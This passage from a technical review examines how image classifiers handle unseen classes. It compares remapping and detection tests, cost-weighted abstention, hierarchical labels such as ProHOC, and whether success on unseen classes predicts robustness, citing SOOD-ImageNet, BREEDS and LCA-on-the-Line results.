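BREEDS holds out subclasses at random, so a typical dog breed is as likely to be in the test set as an unusual one. *SOOD-ImageNet* (Bacchin, Allegro and colleagues, 2024) instead holds out the least typical subclasses, such as wheelchairs from the class "chair". It has about 1.6 million images in 56 superclasses, and about a million of those images are for training.

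Bacchin and colleagues began with 106 candidate superclasses and used WordNet to collect narrower categories for each from a version of the full ImageNet collection. WordNet lists "seed" under "fruit", so they had to remove categories whose images didn't fit the superclass. They used a model that answers questions about pictures to check whether 16 examples from each category all contained the superclass. A person then checked 16 examples from each category that passed. They kept the superclasses that still had at least ten subclasses.

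CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, then scored how well each subclass's pictures fitted the superclass's name. The best-fitting 60% or so became training data, the next group became the Easy test, and the worst-fitting group became the Hard test.

The researchers trained eight networks from scratch and scored them by F1, which combines the share of a class's pictures that the network finds with the share of pictures given that label that belong to the class. A perfect score is 1. ResNet50 scored 0.62 on the Easy test and 0.46 on the Hard test. The other networks' scores fell by similar proportions, between 24% and 28%. MobileNetV3, with 4.3 million adjustable values, did slightly better than ResNet50, which has 23.6 million. The largest vision transformer scored only 0.25 and 0.19, perhaps because it needed more data or longer training. Neither of two methods of adding altered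 or generated training pictures improved the scores significantly.

These drops are not comparable with those in BREEDS. Bacchin and colleagues use held-out subclasses in both tests and give no score on familiar ones, so the total loss from unfamiliarity is unknown. The Hard test is also made up of the pictures that CLIP matched least well with their superclass. Some may show unusual chairs, but in others the chair may be barely visible or the label doubtful. A check of 16 pictures per subclass would miss many of the doubtful ones, and Bacchin and colleagues did not test people on the same pictures.

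### Newer methods and pretrained models

The BREEDS networks of 2020 learned only from the training subclasses. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tests networks with the same restriction that learn how pictures of each class are distributed, then choose the label under which a new picture is most probable. Trained from scratch on Living-17 and Entity-30, they were more accurate on held-out subclasses than 2020 networks with the same accuracy on known ones, and the advantage was much larger on Entity-30. Pretraining can't explain this advantage, so at least part of the earlier networks' drop in accuracy on held-out subclasses came from how they learned, though those baselines were already five years old.

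The evidence is less clear for models pretrained on large collections. Bacchin and colleagues asked four vision-language models to describe each test picture in one word and accepted the name of either the superclass or the subclass. The best model, LLaVa, scored 0.46 on the Easy test and 0.35 on the Hard test, below most of the networks trained from scratch. Much of this shortfall could come from the scoring, which counts a correct synonym as an error. The four models' relative drops from Easy to Hard were 16% to 23%, slightly smaller than those of the other networks. These models are at least two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

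On a second task, marking which pixels belong to the object, the pretrained models' scores fell by 8% to 9% between the Easy and Hard tests, while those of networks trained from scratch fell by 21% to 25%. But Bacchin and colleagues generated the outlines used for scoring with other large pretrained models and had people discard the bad ones, which removed 35% of the Easy pictures and 41% of the Hard ones. The remaining pictures were ones that pretrained models could outline well, which may have favoured similar models in the test.

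In *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, Wang, Liu and Kong (2025) adapt CLIP to a new task with a few labelled pictures per class, and their benchmarks include Living-17 and Entity-30. They retrieve related pictures from an outside source, such as the web collection LAION-400M, and use them to decide when to stop training and how many layers to adjust. This helps keep CLIP from overfitting the few labelled pictures. In their ImageNet experiments, adjusting only the top four layers worked better than adjusting all of them, both on ordinary test pictures and on sketches, artworks and other shifted versions of the known classes.

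In a BREEDS task, such a method could be exposed to the held-out subclasses twice before the test. CLIP's pretraining pictures very probably include Great Pyrenees and polar bears, often with captions that name them, and a search of a web collection for "dog" or "bear" would probably return more. A high score on Living-17 could then mean that the model generalises well from two subclasses to others, or that it had already learned to recognise the others.

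It is therefore unclear whether pretraining on large datasets has narrowed the gap that BREEDS was built to measure. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by training one model on an open pretraining collection and another on the same collection without the held-out subclasses, then comparing both on the same test.

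## What graceful degradation requires: a similar label, a broader label or no answer

In engineering, a system degrades gracefully if it keeps working at a lower level when some of its parts fail, as when an aircraft loses one of its two engines and flies on more slowly. Dymond cites a 1991 paper by Herlihy and Wing for this sense and adapts it to machine learning, where the disruption comes from the input instead of a broken part. By Dymond's definition, a model degrades gracefully if its performance drops as little as possible when inputs move away from the training data.

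Dymond adds that the errors matter less than how they occur, because networks often make them with high confidence. To degrade gracefully, a classifier should therefore lose performance slowly as pictures become less familiar, make errors that do little harm, and indicate when its answer is uncertain.

Remapped accuracy doesn't fully test any of the requirements for graceful degradation. A test on trucks measures accuracy at one distance from the training data, but tests at several distances are needed to show whether accuracy declines slowly. Two networks that both score 70% on trucks might score 60% and 15% on excavators. Remapped accuracy can't be calculated for images much further from the training data, such as a page of handwriting, which has no sensible target label among automobiles, ships and animals. It also doesn't account for the consequences of each answer or the classifier's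 confidence in it.

Dymond describes several acceptable responses to an unfamiliar input. A model can report that it is unsure, name the object from a description (zero-shot learning), or give a coarser label. For example, a drone surveying a disaster area might recognise that land is flooded without identifying the type of land underneath. The operators can also retrain the model on the new data. A remapping test rewards giving the object the name of something similar, which is not among these options.

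### A bus labelled "truck" with 95% confidence

Suppose a traffic classifier has a label for trucks but none for buses, and it labels a bus "truck" with 95% confidence. This is a success in a remapping test with "truck" as the target, but a failure in a detection test, where the classifier should flag every object from an unseen class. The table compares four possible outputs, assuming the detector flags any picture with a confidence below 0.8.

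| Output for the bus | Remapping test | Detection test |
|---|---|---|
| "truck", 0.95 | pass | fail |
| "truck", 0.40 | pass | pass |
| "tree", 0.95 | fail | fail |
| "tree", 0.40 | fail | pass |

The remapping result depends only on the label, and the detection result depends only on the confidence, so a network could in principle do well on both by answering "truck" with low confidence. This is difficult in practice because the wheels and windows that make "truck" a sensible answer also tend to raise the network's confidence.

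Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, provide some evidence that detection works worst on unseen classes that resemble known ones, which are the classes best suited to a remapping test. They held out bird species, car models and aircraft variants, and sorted them by how many visual attributes they shared with the known classes. For birds there were 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. The detector used the highest raw score before softmax. Its AUROC fell from 88.3% on the least similar birds to 79.3% on the more similar ones, from 94.0% to 82.2% on cars and from 90.7% to 82.3% on aircraft.

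Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, argue that a classifier should abstain when it sees an unseen class, because none of its labels is right. They contrast their benchmark with BREEDS, where a held-out subclass always has a right label. Vaze and colleagues warn that forcing every object into a training category could lead a self-driving car to make unsafe decisions. If the classifier confidently labels a bus "truck", the operators also have no reason to collect pictures of buses, so the gap in the training data may persist.

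The main argument for giving some label is that a bare warning that an object is unfamiliar is hard to act on. *ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) gives the example of a car that encounters a unicycle. If the car's other components treat bicycles, electric scooters and mopeds alike, the useful information is that the unicycle is a slow-moving vehicle, which the warning doesn't provide. Wallin and colleagues don't want the classifier to answer "bicycle" either, but in this car that label would lead to much the same driving as "slow-moving vehicle".

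The two sides also tend to consider different kinds of unseen classes. To build their benchmark, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz averaged a network's features for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then repeatedly merged the most similar groups to form a tree. They took 266 known classes from one side of the root and 266 unseen classes from the other. Most of the unseen classes therefore probably have no close match among the known labels, which makes abstaining the natural response. By contrast, a classifier that knows trucks has a similar label available when it is shown a bus.

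### What an error costs

The disagreement is easier to settle for a particular task if the experimenter writes down what each answer costs. Let $C(u, a)$ be the cost of giving answer $a$ to an object of class $u$, where $a$ can be a known label or no answer. For $n$ pictures, the average cost is

$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} C(u_j, a_j)$$

Both tests are special cases of this formula. A remapping test in effect assigns a penalty of 0 to the target label and 1 to everything else, including no answer. A detection test assigns 0 to no answer and 1 to every known label. Few real tasks fit either set of penalties. The table gives invented penalties for three tasks, including a penalty of 0.2 whenever a person has to look at the picture.

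| Unseen object and task | Most similar known label | Unrelated known label | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, counting large vehicles | "truck": 0 | "tree": 1 | 0.2 |
| Bus, fining trucks on a road closed to them | "truck": 5 | "tree": 0 | 0.2 |
| Poisonous mushroom, advising a forager | edible lookalike: 1,000 | a known poisonous species: 0 | 0.2 |

Labelling a bus "truck" does not change the count of large vehicles, but if the label is used to issue fines, an innocent driver is penalised. If the forager's mushroom is poisonous, the name of an edible lookalike is the worst possible answer, while the name of an unrelated poisonous species is harmless because the forager leaves the mushroom alone.

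A network that gives the most similar label 90% of the time and the unrelated one otherwise has a remapped accuracy of 90% on all three tasks. Its average loss is 0.1 for counting, 4.5 for fines and 900 for mushrooms. Always declining to answer would give a loss of 0.2, so answering is better only for counting. A network with a remapped accuracy of 10% would do worse at counting, with an average loss of 0.9, but its loss for mushrooms would be 100, a ninth of the first network's.

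Choosing the target differently doesn't solve this. An experimenter could make the unrelated poisonous species the target, but nothing in the pictures would lead the network to predict it. Choosing by taxonomic distance doesn't work either, because a poisonous mushroom can be closely related to an edible one. A remapping test can show that a network responds to visible similarity, but the experimenter needs to know how harmful each mistake would be to judge whether that is desirable.

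### When answering pays

Kang and colleagues tested a way to build such costs into training. In their task, a classifier earns 1 for a correct label, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. If the label is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward for answering is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p) \cdot (-4) = 5p - 4$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 0.8. More generally, with a reward of $r$ and a penalty of $c$, the expected score from answering is positive if $p > c/(r + c)$. For a mushroom adviser that gains 1 from a correct answer and loses 1,000 from a wrong one, the threshold is about 0.999.

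They trained one network to predict the reward for each possible action, either choosing a particular label or abstaining, and had it take the action with the highest prediction. The design uses the tendency of outputs to move towards the optimal constant solution. With ten equally common classes, any fixed label is correct one time in ten, so its average reward is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, while abstaining always gives 0. A network whose predictions revert completely to these averages will therefore abstain.

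The predicted reward doesn't have to revert completely. If it starts near 1 for a familiar automobile and moves towards −3.5, it reaches zero 22% of the way there, and abstaining is the better choice from then on. This matters because the ordinary networks that Hein and colleagues measured had moved only a small part of the way towards the constant on pictures from unseen classes.

Kang and colleagues compared the reward-predicting network with a standard classifier on CIFAR-10 with added noise, on household objects in new visual styles and on two BREEDS tasks. The two earned similar rewards on pictures like the training data. As the shift increased, the network abstained more often and its advantage in reward grew, while the standard classifier almost never abstained. The network's reward was also fairly close to that of an "oracle", a classifier whose confidence the researchers had corrected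 on the shifted pictures before applying the best threshold.

The standard classifier is a weak baseline here because abstaining was never the best action for any picture during training, so it wasn't trained to abstain. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary classifier with a threshold of 0.8, adjusted on familiar pictures only, but the comparison doesn't include one. Kang and colleagues say that their method probably isn't the best available, and that they mainly wanted to show how the training objective affects behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

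All four datasets also have a correct label available for every picture. For a picture from an entirely unseen class, every label would be wrong and earn −4, so the best policy would be to abstain every time. It is unclear how often the network would abstain. If a bus looked 95% likely to be a truck, the network would predict a reward of $5 \times 0.95 - 4 = 0.75$ and answer. Reward prediction helps with pictures that give weak evidence for every label, but not with pictures that closely resemble a known class.

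A threshold also works only if the confidence is accurate. In Li and Hoiem's experiments with new animal species, answers with at least 99% confidence were wrong 8.7% of the time. Those answers would still receive an average reward of 0.57 under Kang and colleagues' reward scheme. The average would fall below zero if the penalty for an error exceeded about 10.5, and it would be about -86 at a penalty of 1,000.

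### A broader label

A classifier can also answer with a category that includes the object. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition*, arrange the known classes in a tree and ask for the narrowest category that fits. If the known classes are two breeds of cat and two of dog, the right answer for an Angora cat is "new cat", and for a pika, a small relative of the rabbit, it is "new animal". They propose two methods:

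- The top-down method starts at the root and chooses a branch at each level. It stops when the probabilities for the branches are close to even, and answers with the category it has reached. An error near the root affects everything below it.
- The flat method adds a "new" label under every category and puts all the labels into one softmax. It avoids accumulating errors but needs training pictures for the "new" labels.

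There are no pictures of unseen classes to train on, so Lee and colleagues temporarily remove known classes and use their pictures as substitutes. When they remove Persian cats from the tree, pictures of Persian cats become examples of "new cat". When they remove all cats, the same pictures become examples of "new animal".

A network that gives "new" labels more readily will also give them to known objects. To compare the methods fairly, Lee and colleagues adjusted each one until it labelled 50% of known-class pictures correctly, then measured how often it gave exactly the right category for unseen classes. The last column of the table shows the two methods combined.

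| Collection | Known classes | Unseen classes | Adapted older method | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 16,000 | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 40 | 10 | 36.8% | 53.6% |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 150 | 50 | 40.4% | 43.3% |

These figures are low partly because the scoring is strict. "New animal" is true of an unseen cat, but it counts as an error if "new cat" was available. For a picture of an American foxhound, an unseen breed, the older method answered "beagle", which is an error here but would be a very good answer in a remapping test. The combined method gave the correct broader category.

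Wallin and colleagues' ProHOC trains a separate network for each level of the tree. The network for broad groups might learn ear and tail shapes that all cats share, and the species network might learn coat patterns. If an image shows a cat of an unfamiliar species, the broad network should then predict "cat" with high confidence, while the species network's prediction should have low confidence.

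To calculate the probability of a new kind of cat, ProHOC adds two signs of doubt. Let $q$ be the total probability that the species network gives to the known cats, and $H$ the entropy of how it divides that probability among them. Then

$$s = H + (1 - q), \qquad p(\text{new cat} \mid \text{cat}) = \frac{s}{s + q}$$

Suppose the network gives 0.5 to "lynx", 0.3 to "tiger" and 0.2 to animals other than cats. Then $q$ is 0.8, $H$ is 0.66 and $s$ is 0.86, so "new cat" gets 0.52, ahead of "lynx" at 0.30. For the bus, suppose it gives 0.95 to "truck", 0.04 to "automobile" and 0.01 to everything other than road vehicles. Then "truck" gets 0.81 and "new road vehicle" only 0.15. The broader label depends on the same signs of uncertainty as abstention, so both fail when the network confidently mistakes a new class for a similar known one.

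ProHOC then chooses the answer with the smallest expected distance from the truth, counted in steps through the tree. If it assigns probabilities of 0.40 to "lynx", 0.35 to "tiger" and 0.25 to "new cat", the expected distance is 0.95 steps for "lynx" and 0.75 for "cat". So it answers "cat", even though "lynx" is the most probable label.

Wallin and colleagues tested this on iNaturalist19, a collection of species photographs arranged by biological classification. They kept 721 species as known classes and held out 289. For a held-out species, the correct answer was the closest group left in the classification tree.

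| Method | Accuracy, known species | Accuracy, unseen species | Average distance, known | Average distance, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names a species | 72.4% | 0% | 0.85 | 2.23 |
| ProHOC without the entropy term | 66.1% | 18.0% | 0.77 | 1.34 |
| ProHOC | 57.7% | 35.6% | 0.78 | 1.10 |

The full method loses almost 15 points of accuracy on known species, but its answers for them are slightly closer to the truth on average. Some of the lost accuracy presumably comes from replacing correct species names with the group above, which is only a short distance away. For unseen species, the average distance falls by half. Whether this is a good exchange again depends on how serious each kind of error is. A naturalist recording common birds may prefer the method in the first row, while someone monitoring for invasive species may prefer the one in the last.

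Another of their measurements resembles a remapping test that accepts any known relative. They took the ordinary species network, added up its probabilities within each group and checked whether the group with the largest total was the right one for an unseen species. It was right for 73.6% of the pictures when they specified the level of the tree at which to answer, which suggests that the outputs for unseen species contain a lot of usable information. The figure is inflated because some of the groups are very broad, and because the network started from ImageNet weights that had probably been trained on many similar plants and animals. On aircraft, the same check gave 50.3%, compared with 67.3% for networks trained directly on the broader groups.

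Wallin and colleagues also let ProHOC give no answer by stopping at the root of the tree when a picture belongs nowhere in the hierarchy. A similar label, a broader label and no answer then correspond to stopping at different depths in the same tree. In the aircraft experiment, ProHOC stopped at the root for 78% to 94% of the pictures from three unrelated collections, while accuracy on the aircraft fell from 50.3% to 47.1%.

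A broader label works only if the tree groups classes by visible features. Wallin and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation because the method can't recognise an unseen class that shares no visible features with its group. The groups also have to suit the purpose. A self-driving car can act on the label "slow-moving vehicle", but a forager learns very little from the name of a mushroom genus that includes both edible and deadly species.

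### Declining to answer

Rejection was unreliable in Belghazi and Lopez-Paz's 2021 experiments, even though the unseen classes looked unlike the known ones. They measured doubt by the entropy of the output and set the threshold to keep about 95% of known-class pictures. An ordinary ResNet50 kept 94.1% of known-class test pictures but flagged only 38.2% of those from unseen classes. Across seven training methods, with and without averaging several networks, the share of unseen-class pictures flagged stayed between 31% and 40%.

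Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 pictures come from unseen classes. At these rates, the ResNet50 would flag 38 of them and give the other 62 a known label. It would also flag about 53 of the 900 known pictures, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms. The network's AUROC of 86.9% can make its performance sound much better than this.

Vaze and colleagues argue that the simplest way to improve rejection is to train a better classifier. Across three methods and five standard benchmarks, accuracy on known classes and AUROC on unseen ones correlated at 0.95. Part of this correlation probably comes from differences between the benchmarks, since handwritten digits are easier than photographs both to classify and to reject when unseen. The evidence from ImageNet is more convincing because the pictures stay the same and only the network changes. The correlation there was 0.88 for unseen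 classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones, and it was almost perfect among five ResNets of different depths.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in many of those "unseen" pictures, but these objects probably don't explain the correlation, because they tend to count against better classifiers.

Better training also had a large effect on smaller benchmarks. Vaze and colleagues trained for longer, altered the training pictures in more ways, smoothed the labels and used the highest raw score instead of softmax confidence. On Tiny ImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unseen ones, AUROC rose to 83.0% from a previously reported baseline of 57.7%, slightly above the 79.3% of the best specialised method at the time. They still conclude that these detectors are far from perfect and that nobody should rely on them alone.

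More recent work has not produced a single best method. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared a large set of detectors on a convolutional network trained from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer that they adapted. They used four sets of known classes, each with 10 to 200 labels, and sorted the unfamiliar image collections into near, middle and far by their distance in CLIP's features. For each setting, they identified the methods that were statistically tied for best.

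| Task | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ordinary errors on known classes | scores based on softmax values | scores based on softmax values |
| Detecting near collections | mainly scores based on raw outputs | gradient size, or how well the main patterns in the training features reproduce the picture's features |
| Detecting middle and far collections | comparisons with training features, class averages or decision boundaries | the same two as for near collections |

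The number of classes mattered too. Averaging repeated predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off, tended to help when there were many classes but not when there were ten. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute most of these differences to how training arranges the features. In the convolutional network with 200 classes, each class formed a tight cluster around its average, so comparing a picture with those averages worked well. The transformer's clusters were looser, and the same comparison was less useful.

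A developer therefore can't choose a detector from a ranking made on a different kind of network. The study also doesn't show which method would be best for a task where some errors matter more than others. Its main measures track errors as the system accepts answers in order of decreasing confidence, and any known label for an unseen object counts as an error, so labeling a bus "truck" counts the same as labeling it "frog". Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that they didn't fully explore thresholds for tasks where errors differ in importance, and both the vehicle counter and the forager would need that information.

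## Whether success on unseen classes shows robustness inside the known classes

A traffic classifier that has never seen a bus may sensibly label buses "truck" and still fail to recognize trucks at night, in snow or half hidden behind a wall. These trucks have a correct label, and on most roads they outnumber unfamiliar vehicles.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument is:

1. A brittle classifier gives uninformative outputs for unseen classes.
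2. This classifier gives informative outputs for unseen classes.
3. Therefore, this classifier is not brittle.
4. A classifier that is not brittle stays accurate when known classes change in appearance.
5. Therefore, this classifier will stay accurate when known classes change in appearance.

The argument is valid only if "brittle" means the same thing throughout. If it means "gives uninformative outputs for unseen classes", premise 1 is true by definition and premise 4 needs evidence. If it means "loses accuracy when known classes change in appearance", the reverse holds. Either way, the argument needs evidence that the two kinds of performance are linked, and a remapping test measures only performance on unseen classes.

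The limited evidence counts against premise 1. The ResNet18 that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without automobiles tended to label automobiles as trucks, which is a sensible answer. Spratling (2023), in *Comprehensive Assessment of the Performance of Deep Learning Classifiers*, trained a ResNet18 on all ten classes in the ordinary way. It was 94% accurate on ordinary test pictures, 75% on corrupted ones and 0% under a strong adversarial attack. These were different networks, but removing one class from training probably doesn't make a ResNet18 robust. A network can apparently choose a similar label for an unseen class and still be brittle by the usual standards.

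A weaker version of the argument would claim only that passing a remapping test makes robustness more likely. Suppose, using invented rates, that 90% of robust classifiers and 70% of brittle ones pass. For someone who thought a classifier equally likely to be robust or brittle, a pass raises the probability of robustness from 50% to only 56%, while a failure lowers it to 25%. A pass is therefore weak evidence of robustness if most brittle classifiers pass too.

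### A road detector and a set of templates

One can easily construct a classifier that passes a remapping test and fails on known classes. Suppose it labels a picture "automobile" if it detects a road and "horse" if it detects a meadow, and uses better features for its other labels. Its ordinary accuracy will be high if nearly all the automobiles in the training set are on roads and the horses in meadows.

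Suppose 90% of the unseen trucks are on roads and 80% of the unseen deer are in meadows. The classifier's remapped accuracy is 85%, against a shuffled baseline of about 43%, so it passes the check for a constant default. But it can't recognise a car on showroom carpet, so its accuracy on showroom cars could be zero.

Real classifiers behave similarly. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) looked through tens of thousands of photographs that might fool a classifier and found that networks associated snow with shovels, wood with nails, dumpsters with garbage trucks and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds.

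The reverse case is a classifier that stores an outline of each known class in every pose. It smooths the picture, counts the edges that lie almost exactly on each outline, and returns the label of the best match. Smoothing averages out most of the noise, and moderate blur leaves the edges roughly where they were. An automobile might match its own outline at 80% of points in a clear picture and 70% in a noisy one, but match other outlines at only 20%.

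A truck is taller and longer than an automobile, so it might match every outline at about 20% of points. Accidental details, such as a lamp post behind it, would then determine the label. The classifier would spread trucks across all its labels and fail a remapping test, even though it classifies noisy images of automobiles well.

### What the test samples

The general reason is that a remapping test never includes shifted pictures of known classes. Let $P_U$ be the distribution of pictures from unseen classes, with target $m(x)$ for picture $x$, and let $P_S$ be the distribution of shifted pictures from known classes, with correct label $y$. For a classifier $f$, remapped accuracy $R$ and shifted accuracy $S$ are

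$$R(f) = \Pr_{x \sim P_U}[f(x) = m(x)], \qquad S(f) = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim P_S}[f(x) = y]$$

Assume that no picture is both an unseen-class picture and a shifted picture of a known class. For any classifier $f$, we can define a classifier $g$ that gives the same answers as $f$ on all unseen-class pictures and a wrong answer on every shifted picture of a known class. Then $R(g) = R(f)$ and $S(g) = 0$. If we instead make $g$ answer every shifted picture correctly, $R(g)$ is unchanged and $S(g) = 1$. Any remapped accuracy is therefore compatible with any shifted accuracy.

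Accuracy on ordinary test pictures can be used to estimate accuracy on new ones, with a margin of error, because the test pictures are a random sample of the pictures they stand for. This is true even though one can also define a classifier that does well on every test picture and fails on the next one. Similarly, a score on 6,000 trucks can be used to estimate accuracy on other trucks from the same source, but not on showroom cars, because the sample contains none. Any link between the scores on trucks and showroom cars has to come from the kinds of classifier that training tends to produce.

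Spratling makes a similar point about decision boundaries, the borders between regions that receive different labels. Pictures from unseen classes test the space outside the known classes, so they can't show whether the labels inside those classes are correct. Ordinary and corrupted pictures don't test the space outside. With two known classes, a classifier could label all of these pictures correctly by dividing the whole space in half, without any boundary around either class.

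*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives a reason to expect a classifier's performance on unseen classes to differ from its robustness inside the known classes. Training rewards the classifier for responding to the attributes that determine a picture's class and ignoring the rest, so it may well react differently to changes in the two kinds of attribute.

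### Shared features and better mistakes

There is still a good case for the weaker claim that both kinds of performance depend on the same general features. A network that recognises automobiles by their wheels and windows may label a truck "automobile" because it has them too, and can use the same features to recognise a car in a showroom. If networks differ mainly in how much they rely on such features, those with higher remapped accuracy should also tend to have higher shifted accuracy.

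The held-out experiments gave some hints that success on unseen classes goes with robustness inside the known ones. Adversarially trained networks' predictions matched the nearest training picture more often and were more robust to noise, and classes with tighter output clusters tended to require larger attacks. But neither experiment measured remapped accuracy.

The best evidence comes from mistakes on known classes. In an example from *LCA-on-the-Line*, a network that has learned "long neck" and "long legs" should mistake an ostrich for a flamingo or a crane, while one that relies on grass might label it a lion. Only the long neck and legs still help if the ostrich appears in a drawing. To test this, *LCA-on-the-Line* measures how far the wrong labels from 75 models are from the correct ones in a taxonomy, using ordinary ImageNet pictures. The table shows the absolute correlation of that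 distance, and of accuracy on the same pictures, with accuracy on five shifted datasets.

| Shifted collection | Ordinary accuracy | Distance of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs collected like the originals | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Sketches | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that fooled a ResNet-50 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| ObjectNet, objects photographed from unusual angles | 0.52 | 0.96 |

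The result doesn't depend on WordNet. The experimenters built 75 other hierarchies, each by clustering one model's features, and the correlation for artistic renditions stayed between 0.65 and 0.78.

They also trained new last layers with a loss that gave partial credit to similar classes, then averaged the weights with those of an ordinary last layer. Accuracy on artistic renditions rose by 1.0 to 6.0 points for six networks, while accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. This suggests that learning which classes are similar can itself help networks classify pictures that differ from the training pictures, although the averaging may account for some of the gain.

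These mistakes were on known classes, where every picture had a correct label available. A network can learn that ostriches resemble cranes and still respond unpredictably to a kind of bird it was not trained on. The 75 models also came from two very different families, which affects how to interpret the correlations.

### When ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) showed that models with higher ordinary accuracy usually have higher accuracy on shifted pictures, and that the relationship is nearly linear. This is a problem for the weaker claim, because a better network may do better on everything. Remapped accuracy is useful evidence only if it predicts something that ordinary accuracy does not.

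A single straight line no longer fits when the models learned from different kinds of data. Of the 75 models in *LCA-on-the-Line*, 36 learned from ImageNet labels and 39 were vision-language models such as CLIP. Within each family, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on most collections well, but the two families followed separate lines. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels had 73.3% ordinary accuracy and 36.1% accuracy on artistic renditions, while CLIP's ResNet-50 had 57.9% and 56.2%.

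CLIP's training images from the web probably include many drawings and paintings, so artistic renditions may differ less from its training data. This also limits what the high correlations for mistake distance can show, because any measure on which the vision-language models do better would correlate with accuracy on sketches, even if it had nothing to do with general features.

One way to allow for ordinary accuracy, $A$, is to calculate the partial correlation between remapped accuracy $R$ and shifted accuracy $S$. With $r$ for an ordinary correlation across models,

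$$r_{RS \cdot A} = \frac{r_{RS} - r_{RA}\, r_{SA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{RA}^2)(1 - r_{SA}^2)}}$$

A correlation between $R$ and $S$ can arise almost entirely because some networks are better in general. For example, if $R$ and $S$ have a correlation of 0.70, and their correlations with ordinary accuracy are 0.80 and 0.85, the partial correlation between them after controlling for ordinary accuracy is only 0.06.

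### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O

Hendrycks and colleagues built two collections to test the same networks, one with hard pictures of known classes and the other with pictures of unseen classes. The first, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. The researchers downloaded pictures from the web and discarded any that a pair of ResNet-50 networks got right, or for which either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often each type of misclassification could appear and picked clear examples by hand. These steps reduced 81,413 dragonfly pictures to 80. The researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of the collection correctly.

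ImageNet-O contains 2,000 pictures of classes outside the usual 1,000, chosen because a ResNet-50 gave them a known label with high confidence. A model's score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises as the model gives unseen pictures lower confidence than known ones. Random guessing would score about 16.7%.

| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-O score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% | 16.2% |
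| ResNet-152 | 6.1% | 18.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 10.2% | 20.5% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% | 24.8% |

The paper lists both scores for 27 networks, and the correlation calculated from that list is 0.94. This is consistent with the weaker claim, but there are at least two other explanations. Larger and newer networks may do better on both tests because they are better in general, and the comparison doesn't hold ordinary accuracy fixed. It may also matter that both collections were selected using ResNet-50. Networks that work like ResNet-50 will tend to share its mistakes, so they should do badly on both collections, while a transformer has an advantage on both.

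Detection and remapping can score the same answer differently here too, as with the bus labelled "truck". If a network confidently labels an ImageNet-O picture of *Tyrannosaurus rex* "triceratops", the answer lowers its detection score but could count as correct under remapping. The 0.94 is therefore a correlation between accuracy on hard pictures of known classes and low confidence on pictures of unseen ones. The scores date from 2021 or earlier, so they are also a poor guide to how well current models would do.

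ImageNet-A shows that classifiers can also give scattered predictions for known classes. A classifier labeled different frames of a swimming alligator, a known class, as "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

### What happens when texture stops helping

Work on texture suggests that even robustness inside the known classes isn't a single quality. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Geirhos and colleagues (2019) replaced the textures in ImageNet pictures and concluded that classifiers rely heavily on texture and too little on shape. Training on stylised pictures is meant to correct this.

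It greatly improved accuracy on artificial corruptions but raised ImageNet-A accuracy by only 0.13 points. In the BREEDS experiments, the same kind of training lowered accuracy on held-out subclasses. The experiments used different networks, but the results differ enough that improvement on one test is weak evidence of improvement on the others.

Texture can help or hurt a network's remapped accuracy. A network that uses scales to match an unseen snake to a known one might still fail on a line drawing of the known snake, and its remapped accuracy on photographs would not show this.

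### Labelling or rejecting a shifted picture

For a classifier shown a truck in thick fog, "staying accurate" could mean either labelling the truck correctly or declining to answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) treats labelling unfamiliar pictures and detecting them as fundamentally different goals, and suggests that many applications may prefer a correct label when the changes are mild. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes make a picture unusable, so the system should discard its prediction.

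Failure detection, which Yang and colleagues describe in the ImageNet-OOD paper, avoids having to decide this for each kind of change. Under this approach, a detector should accept a shifted picture if the classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise.

Ordinary detectors confuse known objects in an unfamiliar style with unseen classes, as the sketches in the ImageNet-OOD experiments showed. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports a similar confusion. Wang and colleagues found that a ResNet-50's highest raw score separated artistic renditions of known objects from ordinary pictures with an AUROC of 86.7%, compared with 80.3% for an easier set of unseen classes and 75.1% for a harder one.

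*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the performance of CLIP-based detectors varies considerably with the appearance of the known-class pictures, and that adapting CLIP with a few training examples increases this sensitivity.

### Five training methods on the same tests

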